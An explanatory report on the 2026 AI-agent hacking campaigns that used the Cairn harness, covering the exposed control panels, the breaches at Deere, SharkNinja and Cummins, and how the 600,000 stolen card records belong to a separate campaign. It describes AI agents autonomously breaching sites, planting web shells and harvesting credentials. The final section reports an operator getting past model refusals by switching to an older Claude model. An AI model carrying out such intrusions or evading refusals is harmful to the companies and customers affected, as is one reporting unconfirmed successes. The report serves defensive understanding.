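# Victims and exposed data in the October 2026 AI-agent breaches of Deere, SharkNinja, Cummins and other companies

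## What happened and which reports describe it

In the autumn of 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. The victims include the farm-equipment maker Deere, the home-appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins, according to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), a news story published on 19 October. Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the hacker copied from the sites.

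The break-ins are fairly well documented because the hacker left the web pages for running the agents open to anyone who found them. Much less is known about what happened to the data behind the breached websites.

The 600,000 stolen credit card records often mentioned alongside Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins come from a different case. *Autonomous AI Agents are breaking into hundreds of Online Retailers* (Sela, 2026) reported that figure on 22 September for the Israeli company Gambit Security, which had been studying attacks on online shops that went back to July. Those attacks are the September campaign. The break-ins at Deere, SharkNinja, Cummins and the other companies are the October campaign, named for the month they became public, although they began on 25 September.

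### AI agents, harnesses and Cairn

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Unlike a plain chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent built on the same model can run a command on a computer, read the result, decide what to try next and repeat this for hours. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* explains that people still set the task but the software completes it on its own. The hacker's instructions in the October campaign came to fewer than 100 Chinese characters, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story.

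To break into websites, a language model needs a harness, the software around it that gives it tools, memory and tasks. Both campaigns used Cairn, an open-source harness for problems that take many steps. *CAIRN* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a research paper on the method behind it, distinguishes four things that shape how an agent behaves: the model, the loop in which it uses tools, the way the task is organised, and the computing environment with its permissions. Cairn organises the task, so an operator can use it with different models. In the September campaign it ran on a version of DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The October hacker seems to have used both DeepSeek and Claude Code, the coding agent of the American company Anthropic. The software's documentation, oritera's *Cairn*, lists Claude Code among the programs that can do the work inside it.

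Each job in Cairn is a project, usually aimed at one target. A project has an origin, which is what the operator knows at the start (such as a web address), and a goal, which defines success. The agents build up a shared board of "facts", which are things they have found out, and "intents", which are lines of enquiry nobody has followed yet. Agents read the board, propose intents, take one each, and post what they find as new facts, which suggest further intents. They never message one another directly. A human can add a hint at any point, and the project ends when the facts on the board satisfy the goal. The operator follows progress on a control panel, a web page that lists the projects and their results.

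This arrangement suits long, difficult problems better than short ones. Xu and colleagues compared Cairn with a single agent running the same model on 52 mathematics problems and security exercises. Cairn finished sooner on 13 of the 17 tasks that required the most work, but the single agent was quicker on 30 of the 40 security exercises, most of which were fairly light. Cairn also used several times as many tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge. A successful break-in in the October campaign typically took around 23 hours, easily long enough that sharing the work among several agents might be expected to help.

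The board also keeps the dead ends and the abandoned intents. Xu and colleagues say this helps human reviewers trace how the agents got from one finding to the next. It also let an outsider who came upon an open control panel read the history of an attack, which the designers presumably did not want. The documentation defines a fact as a confirmed, objective finding, but the research paper describes it as something an agent has reported, which may be provisional and which later evidence may contradict. An entry recording a successful break-in is therefore initially only the agent's own report that it succeeded.

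Cairn's author, who uses the name "le1xia0" on social media, acknowledged a message from Reuters but did not immediately answer its questions. In a post on X, the author wrote that the platform "was not designed for hacking attacks" and that they did not intend any harmful use. The documentation only partly supports this. It describes Cairn as a general-purpose problem-solving engine and tells users to work only where they have explicit permission, but it also names penetration testing (breaking into a system, with the owner's consent, to find its weaknesses) as the first field in which the software proved itself. Authorised tests and criminal attacks involve much the same technical work, and the owner's permission is separate from the software.

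### Breach, access and exfiltration

News stories tend to use "hacked" for several different events. To tell them apart, suppose a small shop sells garden furniture online. Its website runs on a rented server, its customers' names, addresses and orders are stored in a database on a second machine, and a payment company processes card payments.

An intruder breaches a shop's website by using a flaw in it to plant a web shell, a hidden file that lets the intruder run commands on the server later. The breach is serious because the shop has lost control of a machine, but nobody has looked at a customer's record yet. The intruder accesses data only if they also get into the database and open the list of orders, and exfiltrates it only if they then copy the list to a computer somewhere else. The breach makes these later steps easier but doesn't guarantee them, since the database may be well defended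 or the intruder may have wanted only the web shell.

That last possibility matters in the October campaign because a web shell can give an intruder persistent access, a way back into a system after the first break-in. The intruder can use that access months later or sell it. *Inside Cairn* (2026), by Snorre Fagerland, the principal threat researcher at the security company NorForge, brought the campaign to light. Fagerland judged that the hacker wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems in order to make money from it later. The report also reproduces a Cairn project against a major American online retailer that reached its goal as soon as the agents had planted a web shell. Such a project is good evidence of a breach, but it is no evidence either way about whether customer data was taken.

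A thief can steal card details without touching the database. Suppose the intruder in the furniture shop adds a skimmer, which is code that copies card details as customers type them, to the checkout page. The intruder then gets the card details from every new order, even though the shop has never stored a card number and its order records are intact. An assurance that a website stores no sensitive data is therefore less reassuring for a checkout page than for a page of product manuals.

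### The reports and their dates

| Date (2026) | Campaign | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July | September | Earliest known activity in the attacks on online retailers |
| 10–15 September | September | The operator launches 105 Cairn projects; at least 27 companies suffer some degree of compromise |
| 22 September | September | Gambit Security publishes its report, including the count of at least 600,000 card records |
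| 25 September | October | The Chinese-speaking hacker sets agents on shopping sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan |
| From about 2 October | October | Fagerland finds open Cairn control panels and begins to watch the activity on them |
| 19 October | October | NorForge publishes Fagerland's report; Reuters publishes its story and names Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins |

Three organisations did the original work, and they were looking at different things.

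Gambit Security had the most direct access to the stolen data. Its threat intelligence team, led by Eyal Sela, recovered the operator's staging server, a computer on which an attacker keeps tools, logs and stolen data. The team found stolen data and related tools there. It also confirmed skimmers on victims' live websites or in the records of services that scan the web. For other findings, it relied on logs and the agents' own claims of success, some of which it could not check. Sela defends this by saying that the team verified a substantial part of the claims by the other two methods, and those held up. That argument is reasonable, but Sela also allows for a "few errors or inaccuracies" in the interim report. The team could examine only 48 of the 105 Cairn projects from mid-September because the other 57 were no longer on the server.

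Gambit's report gave Fagerland the lead that resulted in NorForge's report. It listed Cairn among the attacker's tools, and Fagerland knew that such tools often have a web interface that operators leave unsecured. Searches with commercial services that index machines on the internet found many open Cairn panels, more than 20 of them probably run by criminals. Some of the others appeared to belong to legitimate security testers, who were exposing their own clients' weaknesses.

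An open panel showed Fagerland roughly what the operator saw: the names of the targets, the weaknesses the agents had found, passwords and other secrets, and whether the break-in had worked. This gives a lot of detail about how an attack was carried out but less about its consequences, since a victim's data might be copied to another machine. The material is also dangerous to publish, so Fagerland blacked out much of it, named no victims of the October campaign, and withheld the panels' addresses until somebody could take the panels down.

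NorForge gave Reuters its report before publication. Reuters reporter Raphael Satter wrote that the news agency identified the victims by independently reviewing the hacker's Cairn activity. It then asked the companies for comment, so the list of named victims rests on what the panels showed and what the companies were willing to confirm. Unlike Gambit in the earlier case, Reuters had no recovered server of stolen files to consult, which partly explains why its story contains so much detail about the break-ins and so little about the data.

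Cairn remained in use after these reports came out. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) described on 23 November how Cairn-directed agents had exploited a "zero-day", a flaw with no fix yet, in a medical imaging application after a day of failed attempts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a less alarming picture in its warning about agent-driven attacks, which appears in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026). In the incidents the centre had seen, the weaknesses were already known and the agents' tools were common, but attackers could work faster, more persistently and more cheaply. The October campaign fits the centre's description at least in its persistence, since the agents tried more than 1,200 sites to get into a little over 100.

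### Two campaigns often told as one

The 600,000 card records come from the September campaign, not from Deere, SharkNinja or Cummins. The dates alone rule out the October campaign as their source. Gambit published its count on 22 September, three days before the October campaign began. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) appeared on 28 September, three weeks before Reuters linked Deere to any of the breaches. Reuters mentions the card theft only as background, describing it as a separate spree that Gambit had documented the month before.

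Many summaries nevertheless conflate the two. They are easy to confuse because both operators used Cairn, wrote their instructions in Chinese and mainly targeted online shops, at a cost of some tens of dollars per target. The numbers are also similar, but the 105 projects that the September operator launched in under a week were attempts, while the October hacker succeeded in breaking into the sites of more than 100 companies. The shared language and tool are weak evidence that one person was behind both, especially since Cairn is free and popular.

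The NorForge findings cover several Cairn users whom Fagerland watched. One of them stole a large quantity of credit card data, but this was not the hacker who broke into Deere's website. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree*, correctly attributes the theft to one of several hackers. But the article mentions it between a paragraph about the Deere and SharkNinja hacker and another about the same hacker's methods, so readers could easily connect the stolen card data to the wrong break-ins. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, states more explicitly that at least three groups or individuals were abusing the platform, for purposes that ranged from persistent access to financial theft.

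Reports also differ on the hacker's identity. Reuters wrote of a "Chinese-speaking" hacker, which is as much as instructions written in Chinese can support. *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* (Fadilpašić, 2026) turns the language into a nationality, which could lead readers to suspect a government. Fagerland found no obvious sign of state-sponsored intrusion on the panels, and as far as he could tell, all the operators were after money.

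## What the hacker's exposed control panels show

### Finding and sorting the panels

NorForge, a Norwegian-led company according to *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (Colliander, 2026), found the hacker's open control panels with Shodan and Censys. These services continually scan the internet and record how each machine responds, so a user can search for every machine that seems to be running a particular program. Cairn's panel is an ordinary web page and easy to identify in such a search. Snorre Fagerland describes a deliberate search, although *Dentro Cairn* (Fadda, 2026) says Fagerland came across the panels by chance. The first attempts found a handful of open panels, and repeated scans over several days found new ones coming online.

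So many panels were exposed because Cairn ships without a login, as the developer slabb (2026) reported in *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login* after reading the source code and running a copy. Operators have to add a password themselves. Some had done so, and Fagerland could not see inside their panels. His evidence therefore covers only operators who left their panels open, and the hacker behind the October campaign may also have had better-protected ones.

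An open Cairn panel can belong to a student trying out the software, a security firm testing a paying client, or a thief. Some of the panels Fagerland found were empty, and others looked like demonstrations or the work of red teams, specialists whom companies hire to attack their own systems. He set these aside and judged more than 20 of the rest to be probably malicious. The list of targets is probably the best clue. A hired tester normally works on the systems of a client who has agreed to it, and hundreds of unrelated shops in four countries are unlikely to have hired the same tester. Deere and SharkNinja also responded as victims of an attack when Reuters asked them about the break-ins, which supports the judgement that the October campaign was malicious.

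Fagerland then grouped panels that seemed to have the same operator, based on their targets, language and instructions. He calls each group an activity cluster and labels it with a number and the prefix AIA, for "AI Activity". AIA0001 is the Chinese-language cluster behind the October campaign. With more than 1,100 projects across 14 panels, it is by far the most active cluster he saw. Its operator mostly rented space for the panels on the network of one hosting company, Cgi Global Limited.

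Fagerland has high confidence that AIA0001 is malicious, but describes the 14 panels only as "likely associated" with it. If one or two belonged to somebody else, the campaign would be somewhat smaller than the published totals suggest. It is also unclear how many people are behind the AIA0001 cluster. Reuters writes of one hacker, while Fagerland's report uses "group" and "actor" more or less interchangeably. Nothing published from the panels rules out a small team that shared its instructions.

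### How the hacker chose the targets

Fagerland reproduces a translation of a typical AIA0001 task. Its opening describes the sites to the agents as confirmed, genuine online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, with traffic of between 200,000 and 1.5 million, presumably visits a month. It adds that a check with Playwright, a tool that lets a program operate a web browser, has verified that the sites accept orders.

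Before Cairn started, somebody or some program had therefore collected the addresses of shops, looked up how busy they were and gone through the steps of buying something. Fagerland thinks the hacker had largely automated the supply of tasks too. The agents worked alone once they had a target, but the operator had already decided what kind of business to attack and what would count as success. This qualifies Fagerland's remark to Reuters that agents can now carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention.

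The filters make sense for someone who wants to profit from payments, because busy sites that take orders handle a lot of money. The upper limit on traffic is harder to explain. The hacker may have wanted to avoid the largest retailers, which tend to have big security teams, or these sites may have been one batch from a longer list.

Fagerland describes the targets as a wide range of organisations, mostly in the United States, Japan and Australia. Canada is on the hacker's list but not in that summary, so probably fewer of the targets were there. Nothing in the task singles out a company by name or reputation. Deere and Cummins may well have qualified just because large manufacturers also sell parts and merchandise online, and a family business whose site had a similar number of visitors would have been as good a target. The famous companies in the headlines are probably not typical of the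 victims.

SharkNinja does not match the filters well. It told Reuters that the hacked site carried only product support information, so customers could not have placed orders there. The agents may have started from the company's online shop and moved to a nearby machine that was easier to hack, as they did in at least one other case. Or the hacker may have used other lists with looser filters.

### Motive and attribution

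Fagerland thinks the hacker wanted lasting access, which can make a break-in serious before the intruder has taken anything. If the furniture shop from the earlier example repairs the flaw that let the intruder in, the web shell is still there, and the intruder can use it to come back and add a skimmer to the checkout page. Until then, the owner has little reason to suspect anything, because orders arrive and payments go through as usual.

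The choice of victims supports a financial motive. Shops with a working checkout are attractive to thieves, and an intelligence service would have little obvious use for several hundred of them. Fagerland thought money was the motive behind all the malicious panels he examined, but he allows that government hackers may use Cairn too and presumably know how to secure a dashboard. A search for unsecured panels would tend to miss them, so his findings are much better evidence about this hacker than about who uses Cairn in general.

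The Chinese instructions do not point to a government either. More than a billion people speak Chinese, many of them in Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and other places outside mainland China, and very few of them work for Chinese intelligence. A hacker could also write in Chinese to mislead investigators, but this one left 14 panels open to the public and so doesn't seem to have thought much about investigators. Using DeepSeek's models is also weak evidence of nationality, because people all over the world use them.

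The attackers' language and software don't distinguish the October campaign from a later one that may have had a different motive. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes attackers who also used Cairn. Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, published the same day and apparently about the same attacks, calls them Chinese-speaking too. They gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 targets. The focus on chip makers, defence organisations and civil society groups suggests espionage more than theft, though that is also an inference from the targets.

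Besides the card thief, Fagerland watched a criminal who tried to get AI agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange, according to Reuters. Reuters calls the hacker behind the October campaign the most prolific of the criminals Fagerland watched.

### Success rate, cost and duration

Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives some of the estimates behind NorForge's cost figures. The table compares them with values derived from the totals in the Reuters story.

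| Measure | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per site | About 8% | 100 companies out of 1,200 sites |
| Success rate per project | About 10% | NorForge's estimate, from Radar Digital |
| Model cost per site | About $4 | $5,000 spread over 1,200 sites |
| Model cost per project | About $5 | NorForge's estimate, including failed and interrupted projects |
| Model cost per success | About $50 | $5 per project, with one project in ten succeeding |
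| Time per success | Just under 23 hours | NorForge's average for AIA0001's successful projects |

The two success rates differ mainly because one counts sites and the other counts projects. For the same reason, the totals of 1,200 sites and 1,100 projects need not conflict. The 1,100 figure counts task records on the panels, according to the Taiwanese news report *駭客用AI代理入侵網站，Cairn逾20個控制台曝露紀錄* (林, 2026). The typical task refers to "websites" in the plural, so a single project may cover several. Both totals are minimums, and the agents were still working while Reuters and NorForge were counting, so counting a few days apart could explain some of the gap.

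The hacker succeeded in 8% of attempts and, at $4 each, could afford the failures. Some of the attempts counted as failures were probably still running. The hacker had selected the sites beforehand and was looking for particular kinds of access, so the rate does not show how many online shops in general are open to such an attack.

The cost is the least certain of these figures. Radar Digital reports that NorForge did not know how many tokens the agents had used, and *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний* (Antipov, 2026) adds that NorForge had no bills to check against. The $50 figure is one estimate divided by another, and it leaves out the servers, the preparation of the target lists and the hacker's own time.

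The identity of the model is also an inference. According to Fadda, one of the labels that operators gave their agents combines the names of Claude Code and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This suggests that the hacker connected Anthropic's program to DeepSeek's model, in which case Anthropic's own models may not have done any of the work. But an operator can call an agent anything, and Fagerland treats the labels as clues rather than proof. If the agents used a more expensive model, the break-ins would have cost more than estimated. Even at five times the estimate, though, a successful break-in would have cost $250, while a professional penetration test usually costs thousands of dollars.

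The 23-hour average covers only successful projects, and Antipov reports that some projects ran for more than five days. The average measures elapsed time, which may include time the agents spent waiting for a slow website or for their turn to run.

If the failed attempts took about as long as the successful ones, 1,200 attempts would add up to 27,600 hours. The campaign had been running for about three weeks, or 504 hours, so an average of around 55 attempts would have been under way at once, roughly four on each panel. This is a rough estimate, and the true number could easily be half or double that, but no single person could have run that many by hand.

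### What a completed project proves

The meaning of a completed project depends on the goal the operator set. 林 explains that some of the projects on the panels ended once the agents had confirmed a weakness, while others required a way back into the system. A completed project of the first kind shows that a system was vulnerable, but not necessarily that anyone broke into it.

Radar Digital likewise reports that the groups defined success differently, which makes an overall success rate hard to interpret. If a quarter of AIA0001's hundred or so successes were only confirmed weaknesses, about 75 would be real break-ins, and the cost of each would rise to about $67.

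The agents can also be wrong. A language model may misread an unusual error message as a sign that its command worked. It may break into a decoy that a security team set up to attract intruders, or into a machine that belongs to a company other than the target. Breaking into the wrong company's machine is a real possibility when the target is a large company, because large companies often pay outside firms to run some of their websites. Cummins, for example, told Reuters it was investigating a report about a site that one of its vendors operates.

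In the break-in that most impressed Fagerland, the agents found no weakness in a big company's main application, so they searched old records for other machines connected with it. They found one with a subtle flaw and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they could run commands on it. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, told Reuters that this was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning beyond a novice running other people's tools. The record clearly shows the agents' persistence, but Reuters describes their success only as something they reported.

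NorForge checked some results itself. Antipov and 林 both describe one case in which it visited the website of a large hardware component supplier and found that the web shell the agents claimed to have planted was still there and working. This is about as strong as outside confirmation can be, since the evidence is on the victim's own server. Several companies have also acknowledged incidents. In the September campaign, other evidence generally supported the agents' claims when Gambit could check them.

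Given this evidence, most of the successes the agents reported were probably real. But outsiders have confirmed only a handful of the break-ins, so "more than 100" is a credible estimate that still depends largely on the agents' own reports.

### Passwords and keys in the open

After the break-ins, the panels exposed data a second time, because anyone who found an open one could read everything that Fagerland read, including passwords and API keys. An API key is a long code that one program uses to identify itself to another, as when a shop's website asks a payment company to take a payment. Somebody who copies the key can often use the service from another computer.

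Another criminal could have read the same page and used the same password or web shell to get into a listed company, without repeating the 23 hours of work. The company would therefore have to remove the web shell and change every password and key that the agents could have seen, including those for services that the hacker never touched.

NorForge found hundreds of such secrets on the panels, and an automated tool classed 11% of them as valid, according to Radar Digital. The real share may well be higher, because such tools can usually test a key for a well-known online service but not a password for a company's private administration page. The figure also does not measure the share of victims with a working secret on display, because one victim may account for several secrets, and some secrets belonged to the operators or, on the panels of legitimate testers, to clients.

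Fagerland reproduces a task in which an operator had typed the login for a server that received stolen data. The login gave full control of the server, so anyone who came across it could have taken whatever was there. Several other criminals might therefore have obtained the stolen data.

The open panels also seemed to let visitors interfere with the agents, but Antipov writes that NorForge did not test this. Tampering with someone else's computer is illegal in many countries, even when the owner is a criminal, and it could have alerted the hacker or destroyed evidence. Without interfering, Fagerland could only watch the break-ins continue, warn the victims and try to get the panels taken offline.

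NorForge worked with Reuters to notify the companies and tried to have the malicious panels removed. Radar Digital reports that some panels were still reachable when the investigation became public because removal depended on the hosting providers. Of the victims Reuters contacted, only Deere, SharkNinja, Cummins and two smaller businesses replied. Some of the others may have dealt with the problem quietly, while others may never have read the warning or may have taken it for a scam.

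### Data taken from the victims

The secrets on the panels show that some data almost certainly left some of the victims' systems, a point the news coverage mostly passes over. When an agent finds a password on a company's server and posts it to the hacker's panel, that is exfiltration as defined here, even if it involves a single line of text. The published accounts do not connect particular secrets to particular companies. Reuters could not establish how much other data was taken, if any, and above all whether the hacker copied customer records.

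A Cairn panel is a poor source for what the hacker later did with a web shell, because Cairn adds nothing more to the board once a project has reached its goal. Any use of the shell after that would have taken place outside Cairn, perhaps weeks later and with other tools.

The stolen files would also normally be kept somewhere other than the control panel. The exposed login in Fagerland's report is for a separate machine, where an operator would be expected to keep large amounts of data. Fagerland does not link that machine to AIA0001, so the login is not evidence that this hacker was collecting customer records. It does show that a panel can point to a store of stolen data without revealing what is in it. To find out what the October hacker took, an investigator would need the victims' server logs or the computer where the hacker kept the copies.

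## What Deere, SharkNinja, Cummins and other victims confirmed

### How the names became public

Snorre Fagerland left the victims' names out of NorForge's report. Reuters identified them from the hacker's Cairn activity and asked the companies for comment. A Cairn project often starts from a web address, which indicates a site's brand more reliably than who runs its server. Reuters wrote that the hacked websites belonged to the companies, and Cummins referred to a site that a vendor operates, but both descriptions can be true of the same site.

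Deere and SharkNinja both treated the break-in as a fact in their replies, so they are very unlikely to have been misidentified as victims. Cummins said only that it was looking into a report.

Reuters did not publish the addresses of the hacked sites, so outsiders can't check the companies' descriptions of them. Withholding the addresses was sensible, since some of the sites may still have contained a web shell. Reuters had seen the hacker's projects and printed the three companies' descriptions without disputing them, which slightly supports those descriptions.

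Reuters quoted only two fragments from Deere and part of a sentence from Cummins, and it paraphrased SharkNinja. The companies may have told the reporter more than the story included, so a missing detail does not necessarily mean a company refused to answer.

### Deere

Deere acknowledged an incident and told Reuters that it had carried out "necessary remediation actions" and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed". It did not deny that the hacker got into a website or saw some data.

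The published fragments don't specify what Deere's remediation involved. Deere may have repaired the flaw that let the agents in, deleted a web shell, changed passwords, or taken the site offline and rebuilt it. Repairing the flaw alone would leave any web shell in place.

It is also unclear which site the hacker broke into. An online shop for branded caps and toy tractors would hold customers' names, addresses and orders, while a site with brochures might hold no personal data. Farmers also store machine and field data in a Deere online service, but Reuters' story does not connect that service with the break-in.

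Deere gave no dates either. The hacker had little time to look around if Deere's own staff noticed the intrusion within an hour or two, but may have had much longer if the company first heard of it from outside. Fagerland found the panels only around 2 October, a week after the campaign began, so a warning from him could have come several days after the break-in.

The word "sensitive" is also ambiguous. Companies often use it for data such as card numbers, passwords and government identity numbers, and may not apply it to a list of names and email addresses. A fraudster could still use such a list to send convincing fake invoices. In the published fragments, Deere did not define the word or say whether it had told any customers about the incident.

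### "No indication" and "no access"

A company that says it has "no indication" that anyone accessed its data is describing what its investigators have found so far. That statement can be honest even if the intruder copied everything, so it is a weaker claim than saying that nobody accessed the data.

Suppose the furniture shop finds a web shell on its server and wants to know whether the intruder opened the customer database. A web server usually records which pages a visitor requested and when, but not everything the visitor sent. The shop may see that somebody used the web shell 40 times, but not what they used it for. Many databases don't record who reads what unless an administrator turns that on. An intruder who controls the server may also be able to delete any records.

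Logs also expire. If the shop keeps them for 14 days and starts looking on 19 October, it will have nothing from before 5 October, and so no record of the first ten days of the October campaign.

A statement that there is "no indication" of access is more reassuring if investigators would probably have noticed access had it happened. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before anyone looks, that the intruder opened the shop's database. If the shop's records had a 90% chance of showing this, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 2%. If they had only a 30% chance of showing it, the chance is still about 15%, even though the shop could issue the same statement.

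Deere did not say how complete its logs were or how long it had spent reviewing them, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to its own. A large company probably keeps better records than a furniture shop, though perhaps not for every minor website. Deere's wording is also somewhat reassuring. It reported "no indication" of access, which covers theft too, because an intruder can't copy data without accessing it. Reporting only no indication of theft would have left open whether somebody had read the data.

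A company needs stronger evidence than an absence of traces to say "no access" with confidence. It might have complete logs on a separate machine the intruder could not reach, or be able to show that the hacked server had no connection to the database. The simplest case is a server that never held customer data.

Companies also tend to make early statements before they have all the facts. Kovacs (2026), in *Revolve Puts Data Breach Victim Count at 1.5 Million*, reported on 9 November that the online fashion retailer Revolve had told Indiana's attorney general that its September breach affected 1,515,073 people. The breach has no known link to the October campaign, but it suggests how long a victim count can take to reach the news, in this case at least 40 days after the break-in. Reuters published Deere's statement 24 days after the October campaign began, and Deere may have known about the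 incident for only part of that time.

The phrase "no material impact", common in breach disclosures, is also easy to misread. The Next Web's *Attacks on US firms have moved from stealing data to stopping production* points out that it is a judgement about a company's finances, not about whether anyone's data is for sale. A company with billions of dollars in revenue could lose a large customer list without a material effect on its accounts. None of the three companies used the phrase in the statements Reuters published.

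### SharkNinja

SharkNinja told Reuters that the hacker broke into a standalone site that held only product support information, and that the company had contained the threat. This is the most reassuring of the three statements because it describes what was on the site. If the site held only support information, the hacker could not have taken customer records from it, even if the logs were poor.

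Harrison Dupré reported a weaker version of the claim on 22 October, writing that the site did not contain sensitive data. That wording allows for customer data that SharkNinja considers harmless, whereas the version in Reuters allows only for product support information.

"Product support information" is slightly ambiguous. It most naturally means manuals, spare-part numbers and troubleshooting advice, all of which SharkNinja gives to anyone who asks. But support sites often also have forms where customers leave their names and addresses when they register a warranty or describe a problem. Such records can number in the millions. The streaming service Crunchyroll lost eight million support records in an unrelated breach, according to The Next Web. The word "only" suggests that SharkNinja meant the freely available material, but the company did not say whether the site had any forms.

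"Standalone" presumably means that the site was separate from SharkNinja's shop and internal systems. The published statement gives no details of how SharkNinja had separated them, and websites on different servers can still share an administrator's password.

It is also unclear whether SharkNinja checked its other sites. If the agents turned to the support site only after failing to get into the company's online shop, the shop's defences probably held, but the shop's logs would still be worth examining.

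Incident responders usually distinguish containment, which stops an intruder from going further, from eradication, which removes whatever the intruder left behind. Taking a site offline contains an intrusion immediately, but a web shell on it would remain when the site came back. SharkNinja may well have done both and used the word loosely. In the published account, it gave no dates for the break-in or the response and did not say whether it had notified customers. If the site really held no customer data, there may have been nobody to notify.

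### Cummins

Cummins said it was investigating "the report of a potential cyber-attack" on a website that one of its outside vendors operates. It did not confirm that an attack or a breach had taken place.

Cummins did not name the vendor, describe the site or say whether data was involved. The phrase "the report" is weak evidence that Cummins learned of the problem from someone else, possibly Reuters or NorForge.

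The companies may have said so little simply because they didn't know more yet. A company usually can't read the logs of a server that another firm runs, so it has to ask the vendor, and the vendor has to investigate before it can answer. The vendor may also have only just learned of the break-in.

Once a company knows the facts, it can say more about a vendor breach than Cummins did. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 12 November that Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, had warned customers about a breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Attackers had accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most of the transcripts were unattributable, presumably meaning that nobody could tell whose they were. Cummins' statement does not give the vendor's name, the kind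 of data accessed or the scale of the breach. Notion may have had more time to prepare its statement, and the Fireworks AI breach has no known connection with the October campaign.

### What a separate website does and doesn't protect

A vendor-run website is usually outside the client's own network, so a hacker who broke into one would not normally be able to reach Cummins' engine plants or payroll. Breaking into a standalone support site would likewise not normally give access to SharkNinja's order database. This protection is a good reason for companies to keep minor websites apart from important systems.

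The separation helps much less if the outside system holds customer data. Iris Plaza, the online shop of the Japanese household-goods maker Iris Ohyama, had this problem in a separate case with no known link to the October campaign. *Iris Plaza Breach May Have Exposed Data of 7.7 Million Customers* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers compromised an external cloud service the shop used and may have stolen the personal information of 7.7 million customers. It is unknown whether the Cummins vendor held comparable data.

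Stolen passwords can also put accounts on other sites at risk. Paganini (2026) reported in *Iris Ohyama data breach may expose personal information of 7.7 million people* that the information at risk included names and passwords. Many people, including staff, use the same password for several accounts, so a thief who gets a customer's password from a shop can try it on the customer's email. If the person who maintained SharkNinja's support site had used the same password for the main shop, the support site would have been less standalone than it looked. A support site with no customer accounts avoids this risk for customers, but it still has at least one administrator whose password could be stolen.

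An intruder can also change what visitors see, even on a server that holds no customer data. People visit a support site when something has broken, expecting to find a phone number or a file to download. A criminal could replace the number with their own or add a fake page asking for card details to pay for a repair, and visitors would trust it because it appeared under a familiar brand. There is no evidence that the hacker did this to SharkNinja or the Cummins vendor, but a company cannot rule it out by stating what data the site held. It would need to compare the site's files with a clean copy and say when any unauthorised changes began and ended.

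A vendor that runs a website for one manufacturer probably runs sites for other clients too, sometimes on the same server. If the attack on the Cummins vendor was real, it might also have affected other clients who aren't on the hacker's target list.

### The other victims

Two smaller businesses also acknowledged being compromised. Reuters did not name them or report what kind of sites they had, whether customer data was involved, or how they responded. Still, they confirmed the success of the hacker's agents more clearly than Cummins did. In all, four companies have acknowledged an incident and a fifth has said it was investigating one.

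The other victims listed in the Cairn data did not return Reuters' messages. Five of the more than 100 victims replied, which is under 5%, though Reuters did not say how many companies it had contacted. The others' silence is not much evidence of anything, because a small business may have nobody who deals with reporters, and a larger company's lawyers may advise against commenting before an investigation is finished.

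The companies that replied are probably not representative of all the victims. Companies with reassuring news have more reason to answer a reporter, and big companies have press offices to do it. The hacker also selected sites that take orders, so a typical victim that didn't reply is more likely than SharkNinja's support site to be a working shop with customer records and a checkout page. The statements from Deere and SharkNinja offer some reassurance to their own customers but very little to customers of the other companies.

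Reuters named only Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins as victims of the October campaign. NorForge found a working web shell on a hardware supplier's website, but the supplier remains anonymous.

### Statements since 19 October

Claims Journal reprinted the companies' statements unchanged on 20 October. Harrison Dupré's article two days later contains no new comment from any of them. As of early December 2026, the October statements are the latest found from the three companies, their vendors and the other victims. A company may have written to affected customers privately or posted a notice that no news outlet reported.

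The table gives the companies' positions as Reuters published them on 19 October. These statements are nearly seven weeks old, and the Cummins investigation may have finished since.

| Company | System affected | Data the company says was involved | Response | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deere | Not specified | "No indication" of access to sensitive information | "Necessary remediation actions" | Incident acknowledged |
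| SharkNinja | Standalone product support site | Only product support information on the site | Threat contained | Hack acknowledged |
| Cummins | Website run by an outside vendor | No comment on data | Investigation | Attack not confirmed |
| Two smaller businesses | Not published | Not published | Not published | Compromise acknowledged |
| Other victims in the Cairn data | Not published | No statement | No reply to Reuters | No confirmation from the companies |

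## Where the figure of 600,000 credit cards comes from

The figure of 600,000 credit cards comes from Gambit Security's investigation of the September campaign. None of the company statements in Reuters' story mentions stolen card numbers.

### The recovered server

Gambit worked mainly from the operator's staging server, which the operator had apparently left exposed on the internet, much as the October hacker later did with the control panels. InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026), a second-hand account, reports that the server was exposed. Sela writes only that the team recovered it.

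Because the server held the stolen files themselves, Gambit could count the cards in them.

The operator used three open-source harnesses. Strix looked for weaknesses in websites and Cairn carried out break-ins. Hermes ran the overall campaign, which included launching attacks, deciding what to do after a break-in and sometimes hacking a target directly. It used Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, after newer models had refused its requests.

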